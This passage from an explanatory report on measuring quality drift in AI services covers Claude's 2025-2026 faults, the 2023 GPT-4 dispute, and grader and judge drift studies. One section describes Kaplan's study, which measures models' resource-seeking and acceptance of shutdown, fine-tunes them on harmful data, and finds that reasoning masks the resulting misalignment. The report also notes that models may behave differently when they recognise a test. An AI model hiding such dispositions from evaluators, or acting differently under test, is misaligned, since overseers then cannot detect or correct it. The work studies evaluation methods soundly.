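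The other two faults affected how the model picks its next token. A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The other fault involved the compiler, which translates Claude's software into instructions for the chip. The software calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, but engineers removed it when they rewrote this code in August 2025, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

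Anthropic also learned only gradually which versions each fault had affected. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected versions on 12 September. An evaluator who started a new baseline after the first announcement would have included several days of faulty Opus 3 answers in it.

### The product changes of 2026

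The reasoning effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort, so the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Most users kept the new default, and many complained about the results. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and later judged it wrong, whereas the deletion of reasoning was a bug.

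Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can consult it to see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, because the stored copy of the conversation had expired by then and processing it again was expensive. But a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. It also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic called these stale sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

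The last change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

The effect on users depended on their habits. Someone who kept the default effort and often resumed old sessions had one problem from 4 March, two from 26 March, one again from 7 April, none from 10 April and a new one from 16 April. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started a new session had none until 16 April. In early April, these two users would have disagreed about whether Claude had got worse, and each would have been right about their own sessions. Together, such experiences looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

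Complaints from the six days between 10 and 16 April could help test this account. If people who had installed the fix kept complaining just as often in those days, either there was another cause or they were still posting about earlier problems. Anthropic published no daily counts of complaints.

### Why recurrence across versions was not enough

By September 2025, the faults had probably affected five versions of Claude, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.1. These versions shared servers and a compiler, and a fault in a shared part will produce errors in every model that uses it. An evaluator who only counted the affected versions might have mistaken the faults for a systemic failure of the model family.

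An evaluator can separate the two explanations by keeping the weights fixed and changing the shared part. The 2025 rollbacks did this, and the corrupted output stopped. Misrouting also differed by platform. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A defect in Sonnet 4 itself should have appeared on all three.

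The length limit is harder to classify. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed that this line had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Deleting it ended the problem in Claude Code. But Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so these models may have a lasting tendency to write worse code when forced to be brief. If so, the error would come back in any other product whose developer wrote a similar instruction. It would still differ from the goblin metaphors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, a habit that came from training.

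News coverage of the 2026 complaints included a better candidate for a systemic failure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.5 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. The rates hardly differ between the old Claude versions and the new one, though Nolan offers them as a sign of the recent decline. Veracode would have needed about 19,000 tasks per model for a one-point gap to be statistically significant. The results look much more like a steady rate of insecure code across the three versions than a recent decline.

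### Rational subgrouping

Each fault was hard to see in an average because it affected only part of the traffic. Quality engineers handle this problem with rational subgrouping, which means choosing samples so that a suspected cause makes a difference between groups and leaves only chance variation within each group. In a factory with five machines, they would chart each machine separately. If they mixed all five machines' output in one daily sample, a worn machine would raise every day's figure a little and no day would stand out.

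Take an invented service with 25 servers that share the traffic equally. A healthy server fails 10% of the evaluator's test tasks. A fault makes one server fail 30%, which raises the overall rate to (24 × 10% + 30%)/25 = 10.8%. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with a 5% test and 80% power, when both rates have to be measured, the evaluator needs this many runs in each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

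Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. For rates of 10% and 10.8%, the evaluator needs about 23,000 runs before the change and 23,000 after it. If the evaluator instead compares the faulty server with a healthy one, the rates are 30% and 10%, and 62 runs on each are enough.

The table keeps the same invented failure rates and varies the share of requests that the fault affects. The 0.8% and 16% shares come from the real routing fault.

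| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | 555,000 |
| 4% (one server in 25) | 10.8% | 23,000 |
| 16% | 13.2% | 1,600 |
| 100% (faulty server tested alone) | 30% | 62 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so it is unsurprising that nobody could identify the routing fault in early August.

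An evaluator will not usually know in advance which server is faulty, but testing all 25 takes only 1,250 runs, 50 on each. A healthy server should have about five failures, so 12 or more would exceed the three-sigma limit and mark a server as suspect. The faulty server has an 86% chance of reaching 12. At least one of the 24 healthy servers also has a 7% chance of reaching it by luck, but a second batch of 50 runs on any suspect would usually expose the false alarm. If the same 1,250 runs were pooled, they would show about 135 failures, compared with the 125 expected if every server were healthy, a difference of less than one standard error.

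Results have to be grouped by the possible cause of the failures, in this case the server. If the evaluator grouped them by day instead, running 50 tasks a day for 25 days with two on each server, every day would include the faulty server and average 5.4 failures, so the chart would look stable. With sticky routing, a hundred requests in one conversation may all go to the same server, so they count as little more than one trial of the routing. The evaluator therefore has to open many separate conversations.

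A group that stands out may also have had its problem before the suspected event. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a machine software update that engineers were introducing zone by zone. After six days, the update stopped automatically because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. The engineers changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, and the update continued. For an AI service, this means comparing each server with its own earlier results as well as with its neighbours.

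Outsiders cannot choose which server handles their requests, but they could have grouped their tests by factors they do control. For the 2026 problems, an evaluator could have run the same tasks at medium and high effort, each in both fresh sessions and sessions left idle for more than an hour. Every run in these four combinations would count towards both comparisons. Running the tasks through the API, which gives programmers direct access to the model, would have helped to distinguish problems in the model from problems in Claude Code, because Anthropic found the API unaffected.

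### Why detection was slow

Anthropic began investigating the 2026 complaints in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

The 2025 tests missed the faults partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the finished task records a success even if the model had to repair a corrupted line along the way. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the routing, because it was routine.

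InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a different criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn. He saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of software against a known right answer, and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is strong for the compiler fault, because an engineer can give the approximate method and an exact one the same list of probabilities and compare the tokens they return. A mismatch reveals an error without grading thousands of answers. But such a test would have had to cover many conditions, since the fault came and went depending on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

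After this episode Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live system. These measures did not prevent the failures of 2026, which depended on conditions that its tests did not reproduce. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even when staff tested the public build, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

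Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks without seeing any loss. The 3% drop appeared only when it used a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or the starting score, which are both needed to judge whether the drop was due to chance. If the score fell from 60% to 57%, a comparison with fresh tasks would need about 4,200 runs with the instruction and 4,200 without it to have 80% power. If 3% means a relative loss, from 60% to 58.2%, it would need about 11,700 of each. Anthropic was also removing several lines and looking at several evaluations, so one of the comparisons could have shown a drop by chance. The drop appeared in both Opus versions, which makes chance less likely, but this is weaker evidence than two separate tests would be because both versions were tested on the same evaluation. Removing the line was still reasonable,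 because doing so had little downside and Anthropic could restore the line later.

Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce Claude's intelligence. A gradual rollout creates rational subgroups, because for a while some users have the old version and others have the new one. The change then separates two groups that the company can compare on the same day.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

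In both years, users suspected that Anthropic was lowering Claude's quality to save computing power. The company said in 2025 that it never reduced quality because of demand, and in 2026 it denied degrading its models intentionally. Nolan reports that this did little to calm customers. Some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's first responses had implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic replied that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full, and acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive at the consultancy Digiterre, who welcomed the explanation but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

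Some of this disagreement is about motive, which measuring failure rates can't settle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic's account mentions both speed and the cost to users of resuming a session, and a change that saves users' tokens also saves Anthropic computing power. Anthropic certainly chose to give up some quality when it lowered the default effort, though it announced that change. Its denial is therefore easier to accept for the bugs than for the change in effort.

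Data could show whether the three causes explain the whole decline. The most detailed challenge to that explanation came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. She dated much of the loss of reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes.

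Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that Opus 4.6, released on 9 February, used "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March. Claude Code had also begun to hide the reasoning from users, so the stored transcripts could lack reasoning that had taken place. A comparison of January with March therefore mixed the effects of a new model version, adaptive thinking, a lower default effort and a change in what the logs recorded. Any of these could have moved the audit's figures, and the logging change could have done so without any change in the model's behaviour.

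The audit's author replied in the same thread as noxa that the decline had persisted for a month at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. If that is right, the lower default cannot explain the decline, and the deletion bug, then less than two weeks old, cannot explain the whole month. The author believed that Anthropic varied the amount of thinking with server load. The audit does not establish this, because it included no matched runs at busy and quiet hours or on other plans.

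InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This evidence is weak because the script targeted five kinds of failure at once and the user published no comparison of results with and without it.

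### Complaints as evidence

The number of complaints depends on how much people use a product, how often it fails and how likely they are to report a failure. Suppose people run a million sessions a week, 10% of them fail, and one failure in a thousand leads to a complaint, for an average of 100 complaints a week. If complaints arrive independently, their standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 10, so the three-sigma limits are 70 and 130. A fault that raises the failure rate to 10.8% adds only eight complaints a week, too few to distinguish from normal variation. A popular post that makes users twice as likely to report a failure adds 100, even if the product hasn't changed.

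Growth also increases the number of complaints. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. If usage had tripled as well, an unchanged failure rate would have produced three times as many complaints. Dividing complaints by the number of sessions corrects for growth but not for publicity. Only the company knows how many sessions there were.

Users' expectations also change. One commenter in the thread under bcherny's reply noted that people had been making this complaint since GPT-4, and thought they became less impressed with a new model over time. Another gave Claude Code almost the same task twice, two weeks apart, and found the second result drastically worse. That is better evidence than a general impression, but one run on each date cannot rule out ordinary variation.

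The rarer a symptom is in healthy models, the fewer reports are needed to justify a search for a fault. Healthy models often write mediocre code, so another complaint about it is weak evidence of a change. They almost never insert Thai characters into an English answer, so a handful of confirmed cases is enough. Complaints, like test results, can also be grouped, for example by coding tool. Two people in the thread said that Claude had declined in the same way in other companies' coding tools, which do not use Claude Code's harness. If such users had complained at the same rate as Claude Code users, the three product changes could not have been the only cause. Two comments are too few to establish a rate, but Anthropic could have calculated one from its feedback records.

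Above all, a complaint can lead engineers to a particular failure. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems of 2026. One user supplied the records of five bad sessions, and bcherny later reported that all five had run at high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Adaptive thinking seemed to be allotting too little reasoning to some questions. Anthropic's later account of the three causes does not mention this problem.

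A user picked the five sessions because they went wrong, so they can suggest this explanation but not confirm it. Cherny recommended switching adaptive thinking off in the meantime. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the records soon reported more poor results. An evaluator could test the explanation by running the same tasks with the setting on and off. If switching it off cut the rate of invented facts from 10% to 5%, about 430 runs with each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

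## Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023, and how to test the test

By the summer of 2023, many users thought GPT-4, OpenAI's main model that year, had got worse, a complaint similar to those later made about Claude. In July, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a paper by three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the dispute over the paper's figures shows how a test can make a change in a model's behavior look like a large loss of ability.

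### Prime numbers and program code

In the best-known test, GPT-4 had to judge whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with a prompt to think step by step and then answer yes or no. In the paper's first version, its score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The general press covered this result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In another test, GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs and checks their results. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March version's programs as written, but only 10% of the June version's.

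Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton researchers, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that neither version could really test for primes. In one March answer, GPT-4 listed every prime that might divide 19,997, then called the number prime without doing any of the divisions. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, might have exposed GPT-4 to fewer primes after March.

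The code test had a similar weakness. The June version usually put its programs inside extra marks that tell a chat window to display the text as code. LeetCode can't run a program with these marks in it, so the test counted a change in formatting as a failure to program.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper on 1 August. They added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and reported the results for primes and composites separately.

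| GPT-4's answers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes judged correctly | 488 of 500 (97.6%) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) |
| Composites judged correctly | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Share of all answers that were "composite" | 36.1% | 98.7% |

The June version scored barely above the 50% that a program would get by always answering "composite". But the March version got 70% of the composites right, which does not fit the claim that it called almost everything prime. The two teams had used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a divisor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, and only about 5% of the composites in this range have no such divisor. About two thirds of all composites in the range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those numbers composite, and everything else prime, would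 score about 84% on the revised test, as the March version did.

The March version may therefore have checked the last digit and done little else. This can't be confirmed from the published totals, which don't separate easy composites from hard ones. Chen and colleagues, however, read eight of the March answers, judged the reasoning mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions correct. On either view, the June version lost at least a shortcut under this prompt.

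For the code test, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the programs again. The March version's score stayed at 52%, and the June version's rose to 70%. This turns the decline between versions into a gain, but with 50 problems the gain is only 1.8 standard errors and may be chance. The number of programs that ran as written fell from 26 to 5, a drop of 4.5 standard errors, so the change in formatting was real.

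Formatting also produced false gains. When GPT-4 answered questions through LangChain, a software framework for building on language models, its score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for the later one, partly because LangChain required a particular format and could not parse many of the March version's answers. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before working out whether a number was prime, so the grader marked it wrong even when it went on to conclude that the number was prime.

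### What survived the dispute

GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed. On the prime questions, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. In a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, which serves as a simple null test. The answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

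Nobody showed that GPT-4 had lost ability in general. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of degraded capability, only of changed behaviour in response to certain prompts. This does not prove that ability stayed the same, because testing it would require looking for the best prompt for each version. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general, and told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drift happens and needs continuous monitoring. OpenAI had acknowledged on 20 July that performance might have got worse on some tasks.

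The distinction between ability and behaviour may matter little to a developer. If a product sends GPT-4's output straight to another program, three extra characters can break that program, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that this was a serious problem. The June version's error on primes was also systemic in one respect, because it recurred on 488 of 500 primes and so would have affected anyone who used this prompt regularly. More trials of the same test could not have settled the dispute, which was about what kind of failure this was.

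### Repeatability and reproducibility

Engineers often check a measuring system with a repeatability and reproducibility study. Usually, two or three inspectors measure about ten parts several times each, without seeing their earlier readings. Repeatability is how closely one inspector's readings of one part agree. Reproducibility is how closely the results of different inspectors, instruments or sites agree. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

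σ²(observed) = σ²(parts) + σ²(repeatability) + σ²(reproducibility)

Suppose the true widths of some metal parts have a standard deviation of 10 micrometres. Repeated readings of the same part vary with a standard deviation of 3, and differences between inspectors have a standard deviation of 4. The observed standard deviation is then √(100 + 9 + 16), or 11.2. The measuring system's own standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5, which is 45% of the observed figure. A common rule in manufacturing is to reject a measuring system when this percentage is above 30%.

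An AI evaluator can study a grader in the same way. Grading the same stored answers twice measures repeatability, and grading them with another judge model measures reproducibility. But a language model, unlike a metal part, can give a different answer each time, so the evaluator also needs a null test of the model itself.

The 2023 prime test would probably have passed a repeatability study, because the March version would have scored near 97.6% each time, but that score would still have been misleading. An evaluator also has to try the test on something whose correct score is known. A two-line program that always answers yes can't test for primes but would have got full marks, so trying it would have exposed the fault in minutes.

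### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

The most thorough attempt to check a test of this kind is Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). It measured changes in how models tend to behave, such as whether they seek more resources than a task needs or accept being switched off. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such reasoning phase.

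For each of these two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model word each one in six ways, giving 180 prompts. A separate judge model sorted the replies into categories, one of which counted as aligned, or acceptable. Kaplan treated the 30 questions as the independent units because replies to different wordings of the same question are correlated. This correlation tripled the variance in some comparisons. A further test used 35 plainly harmful requests that a model should refuse.

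Kaplan compared the two models' replies prompt by prompt. Such pairing can make a test more sensitive, as the 2023 results show. On 340 medical exam questions, GPT-4 got about 15 fewer right in June than in March. Treated as two separate samples, the scores are 1.6 standard errors apart. But only about 41 answers differed between the versions. If the versions were equally good, improvements and declines among those 41 should roughly balance, and a net loss of 15 is at least 2.3 standard errors from zero.

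For the null test, every model answered every prompt twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 models and settings, as expected by chance. Kaplan also had the judge regrade 600 replies, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the main self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve the test much more than using a better judge.

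Kaplan checked that the test could detect a real change by altering models to known degrees. Each model was trained further on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some training sets all the answers were correct, and in others a chosen share gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan used the model trained only on correct answers as the reference, because even harmless training can change a model. On Llama, training on only correct answers lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

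Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the test would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on, so its results varied less. For Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The test of harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 points or more.

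### Reasoning hid most of the change

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed almost unaffected by the harmful training answers until they made up 90% of the total, but with reasoning off, the same weights behaved worse as the harmful share rose.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in aligned self-interest answers, reasoning on | The same, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | The same, reasoning off |
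|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the effect. For the model with 75% harmful training, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the fall from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to help a little, though that result is less certain. Kaplan found the model planning something harmful and then giving an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies, so that pattern does not explain the improvement. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more chance to take effect. The experiments do not show which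 explanation is right.

The table probably understates the change with reasoning on. Kaplan ran those altered models on different servers from the reference model, and an unchanged model's readings varied by up to 3 points between servers. The study's conclusion that the 75% model was within 3 points of the reference does not account for this variation. In a later experiment that ran both models on the same servers, the 75% model was still a detectable 4.4 points worse after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. So reasoning hid most of the change at that level, but perhaps not all of it.

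An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on could miss an error that the same weights would produce regularly under another setting. Operators often shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort. An evaluator therefore has to vary the reasoning setting, among other conditions, before calling an error one-off.

An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the fully harmful model's self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but its combined score fell by only 2.6, well within the noise. Pooling the seven scores diluted the change, just as pooling diluted the faulty server's errors in the previous section.

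Kaplan's results come from deliberate changes to two small models, and larger models may not hide changes to the same extent. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it.

Kaplan also argues that the judge doesn't need to be very good, because its biases cancel if it grades both models the same way. That is true for detecting a change, but the judge's errors can still distort the size of the change. The judge recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers. If it never marked a harmless answer as harmful, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as 7.7, and the 54% in the table would correspond to a true rate of about 70%.

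### When the judge changes

The cancelling also depends on the judge staying the same. A company that monitors a chatbot usually rents its judge model from a developer, who may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether the judge got stricter or the chatbot got worse.

Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Li calls this the anchor set and used 200 answers in the main experiments. The current judge grades all of them once, and the evaluator records how far its scores usually are from the human ones. Then, for every five new chatbot answers, the judge also grades one anchor chosen at random. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, because the answers and their human grades are fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed.

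Li uses a kind of running bet to decide when the gap has shifted. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap g is rescaled to the same range:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A running total starts at 1. After each anchor, the evaluator multiplies it as follows, where g₀ is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score is known:

new total = old total × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)]

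If the judge has become stricter, g is usually below g₀ and the total grows. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows if the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In one of Li's datasets the judge scores five qualities, each with two totals. The chance that any of the ten ever gives a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks.

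Suppose a new judge marks everything 0.15 lower. The gap g falls by 0.075, so with a bet of 1 the total grows by about 7.5% per anchor. It passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 chatbot answers. Real scores are noisier, and when Li told a judge to grade more strictly, which lowered its helpfulness scores by 0.15, the typical delay was 370 answers.

The evaluator combines these totals with an ordinary monitor of the chatbot's scores to decide whether the chatbot or the judge changed. If only the chatbot's monitor gives an alarm, the evaluator attributes the change to the chatbot. If the anchors also give one, either earlier or within the next 300 answers, the evaluator attributes the change to the judge and stops trusting the chatbot's alarm. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, which may set off the chatbot's alarm before the anchors' alarm.

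Li tested this on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. When one Gemini model replaced another as judge, the anchors detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, and the method never attributed the change to the chatbot. This case was easier because the new judge was more lenient and the monitor reacts only to falling scores. In the harder test, with a stricter judge, Li's rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. Half of those streams also contained a real decline, which the rule is not designed to report separately.

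The anchor set has to be large enough, and the judge has to grade it often enough. With 50 anchors and one anchor graded for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams.

Li compared the method with a rolling test at the 5% level, described as the usual industry practice. For each new anchor, this test compares the recent average gap with the original one. It gave at least one false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries, while Li's method gave a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams. The rolling test's high rate came from repeated testing, which also affected Marginlab's tracker. Each stream contained about 240 anchor checks, but neighbouring averages share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm was about the same as from 27 independent tests (1 − 0.95²⁷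 = 75%).

The anchors may not reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic, and their human grades may go out of date. Even if the judge is ruled out, a decline in the chatbot could come from its weights, its system prompt or its servers. If the anchors suggest that the judge has changed and the old judge is still available, the evaluator can grade stored chatbot answers with both versions to see whether the chatbot also declined.

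### Fixed versions and redirected names

Developers often sell the same model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is supposed to refer to one fixed version. An undated name refers to whichever version the developer currently chooses, and the developer can switch versions without telling users. Chen and colleagues compared dated versions, so they knew which models they were testing. But developers withdraw old versions, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

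An evaluator who tests a model through an undated name may detect a change without knowing what changed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated name, which OpenAI could redirect to a different version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Two tests can't show when the change happened or whether it was gradual. They also can't prove that OpenAI redirected the name, because the servers or the judge could also have changed. If the study had also tested a dated version both times, and only the undated name's results had changed, a redirection would have been the most likely explanation.

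An evaluator can also detect a new model behind an old name with less work. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of several OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 2,000 texts in each sample, a gap of 4.3 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator checks ten features and divides the 5% among them, the threshold rises to 5.5 points. The method could tell these different models apart, but a minor update to one model might change its writing much less. The method also can't show whether a change is an improvement.

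Even a dated model name may not guarantee a fixed version, according to Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. Liu used GPT-4o as a judge while another model chose among eleven prompting styles, such as "solve step by step". When the judge approved a style, the software made that style more likely in future. Liu measured how much earlier training on one kind of task changed the model's final mix of styles on another. Zero means the earlier training made no difference.

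In May 2026, eight runs with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gave results from 0.74 to 1.74, with an average of 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same dated version all gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

Chance almost certainly did not cause this difference. If the month made no difference, the eight highest of the 16 results would all fall in May only once in 12,870 times. But the eight June runs used the same code and the same reseller, api2d, which passed the requests on to OpenAI. A fault in either could have affected all eight. The June runs are therefore strong evidence that something differed that month, but they count as little more than one observation for identifying the cause.

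The exact zeros are also suspicious. The software picks styles at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end with identical mixes of styles, even under a judge with new preferences. The mixes would be identical if no training took place, for instance because the judge's replies were missing or unreadable and the software skipped every update. In a related experiment, GPT-4o scored zero for accuracy and showed no preference for any style, and Liu excluded those results as a data artefact. The judge's raw replies from June would show whether the main experiment had the same problem.

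A rerun on 27 June makes a lasting update even less likely. Liu reached the same dated version through another reseller, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned in all ten runs, five with each of two training rules. A silent update could explain this only if OpenAI reversed it within weeks or if it affected only one reseller's customers. A temporary fault at api2d or in the software requires fewer assumptions. The paper describes one DMXAPI result as a replication through OpenAI's official service, but elsewhere says that nobody attempted a replication through that service.

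To find the cause, Liu could send the same requests on the same day through api2d, through DMXAPI and directly to OpenAI, and store every reply. More runs through api2d alone would not identify it. Because the effect is so large, five runs by each route would be enough. Chance alone would put all five api2d results below all five OpenAI results only once in 252 times, so that pattern would probably mean the fault lay with api2d.

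## Four families of open models over three generations

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an evaluator who keeps a copy knows that the version has not changed between tests. Outsiders can't be sure of that with a hosted model such as GPT-4o. Old versions of open models also usually stay available, so evaluators can test several generations of a family side by side. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 01.AI's Yi, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models to find out whether a score for truthfulness, fairness or safety still holds after the developer releases the next version.

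### How far the scores moved

Fan and colleagues chose three releases from each family and gave all twelve models the same 200 questions from each of five tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes, ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell if a statement is toxic, and XSTest checks whether it refuses the right requests. They gave each question with a plain prompt, with a system message, and with an instruction to reason first, so every score in the table is an average over 600 answers.

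| Family, oldest version first | TruthfulQA | BBQ | ToxiGen | CrowS-Pairs | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi (6B, 1.5-6B, 1.5-9B) | 41.8, 39.8, 50.8 | 40.8, 56.3, 63.5 | 47.3, 56.8, 69.8 | 56.8, 56.2, 52.2 | 51.6, 65.2, 74.7 |
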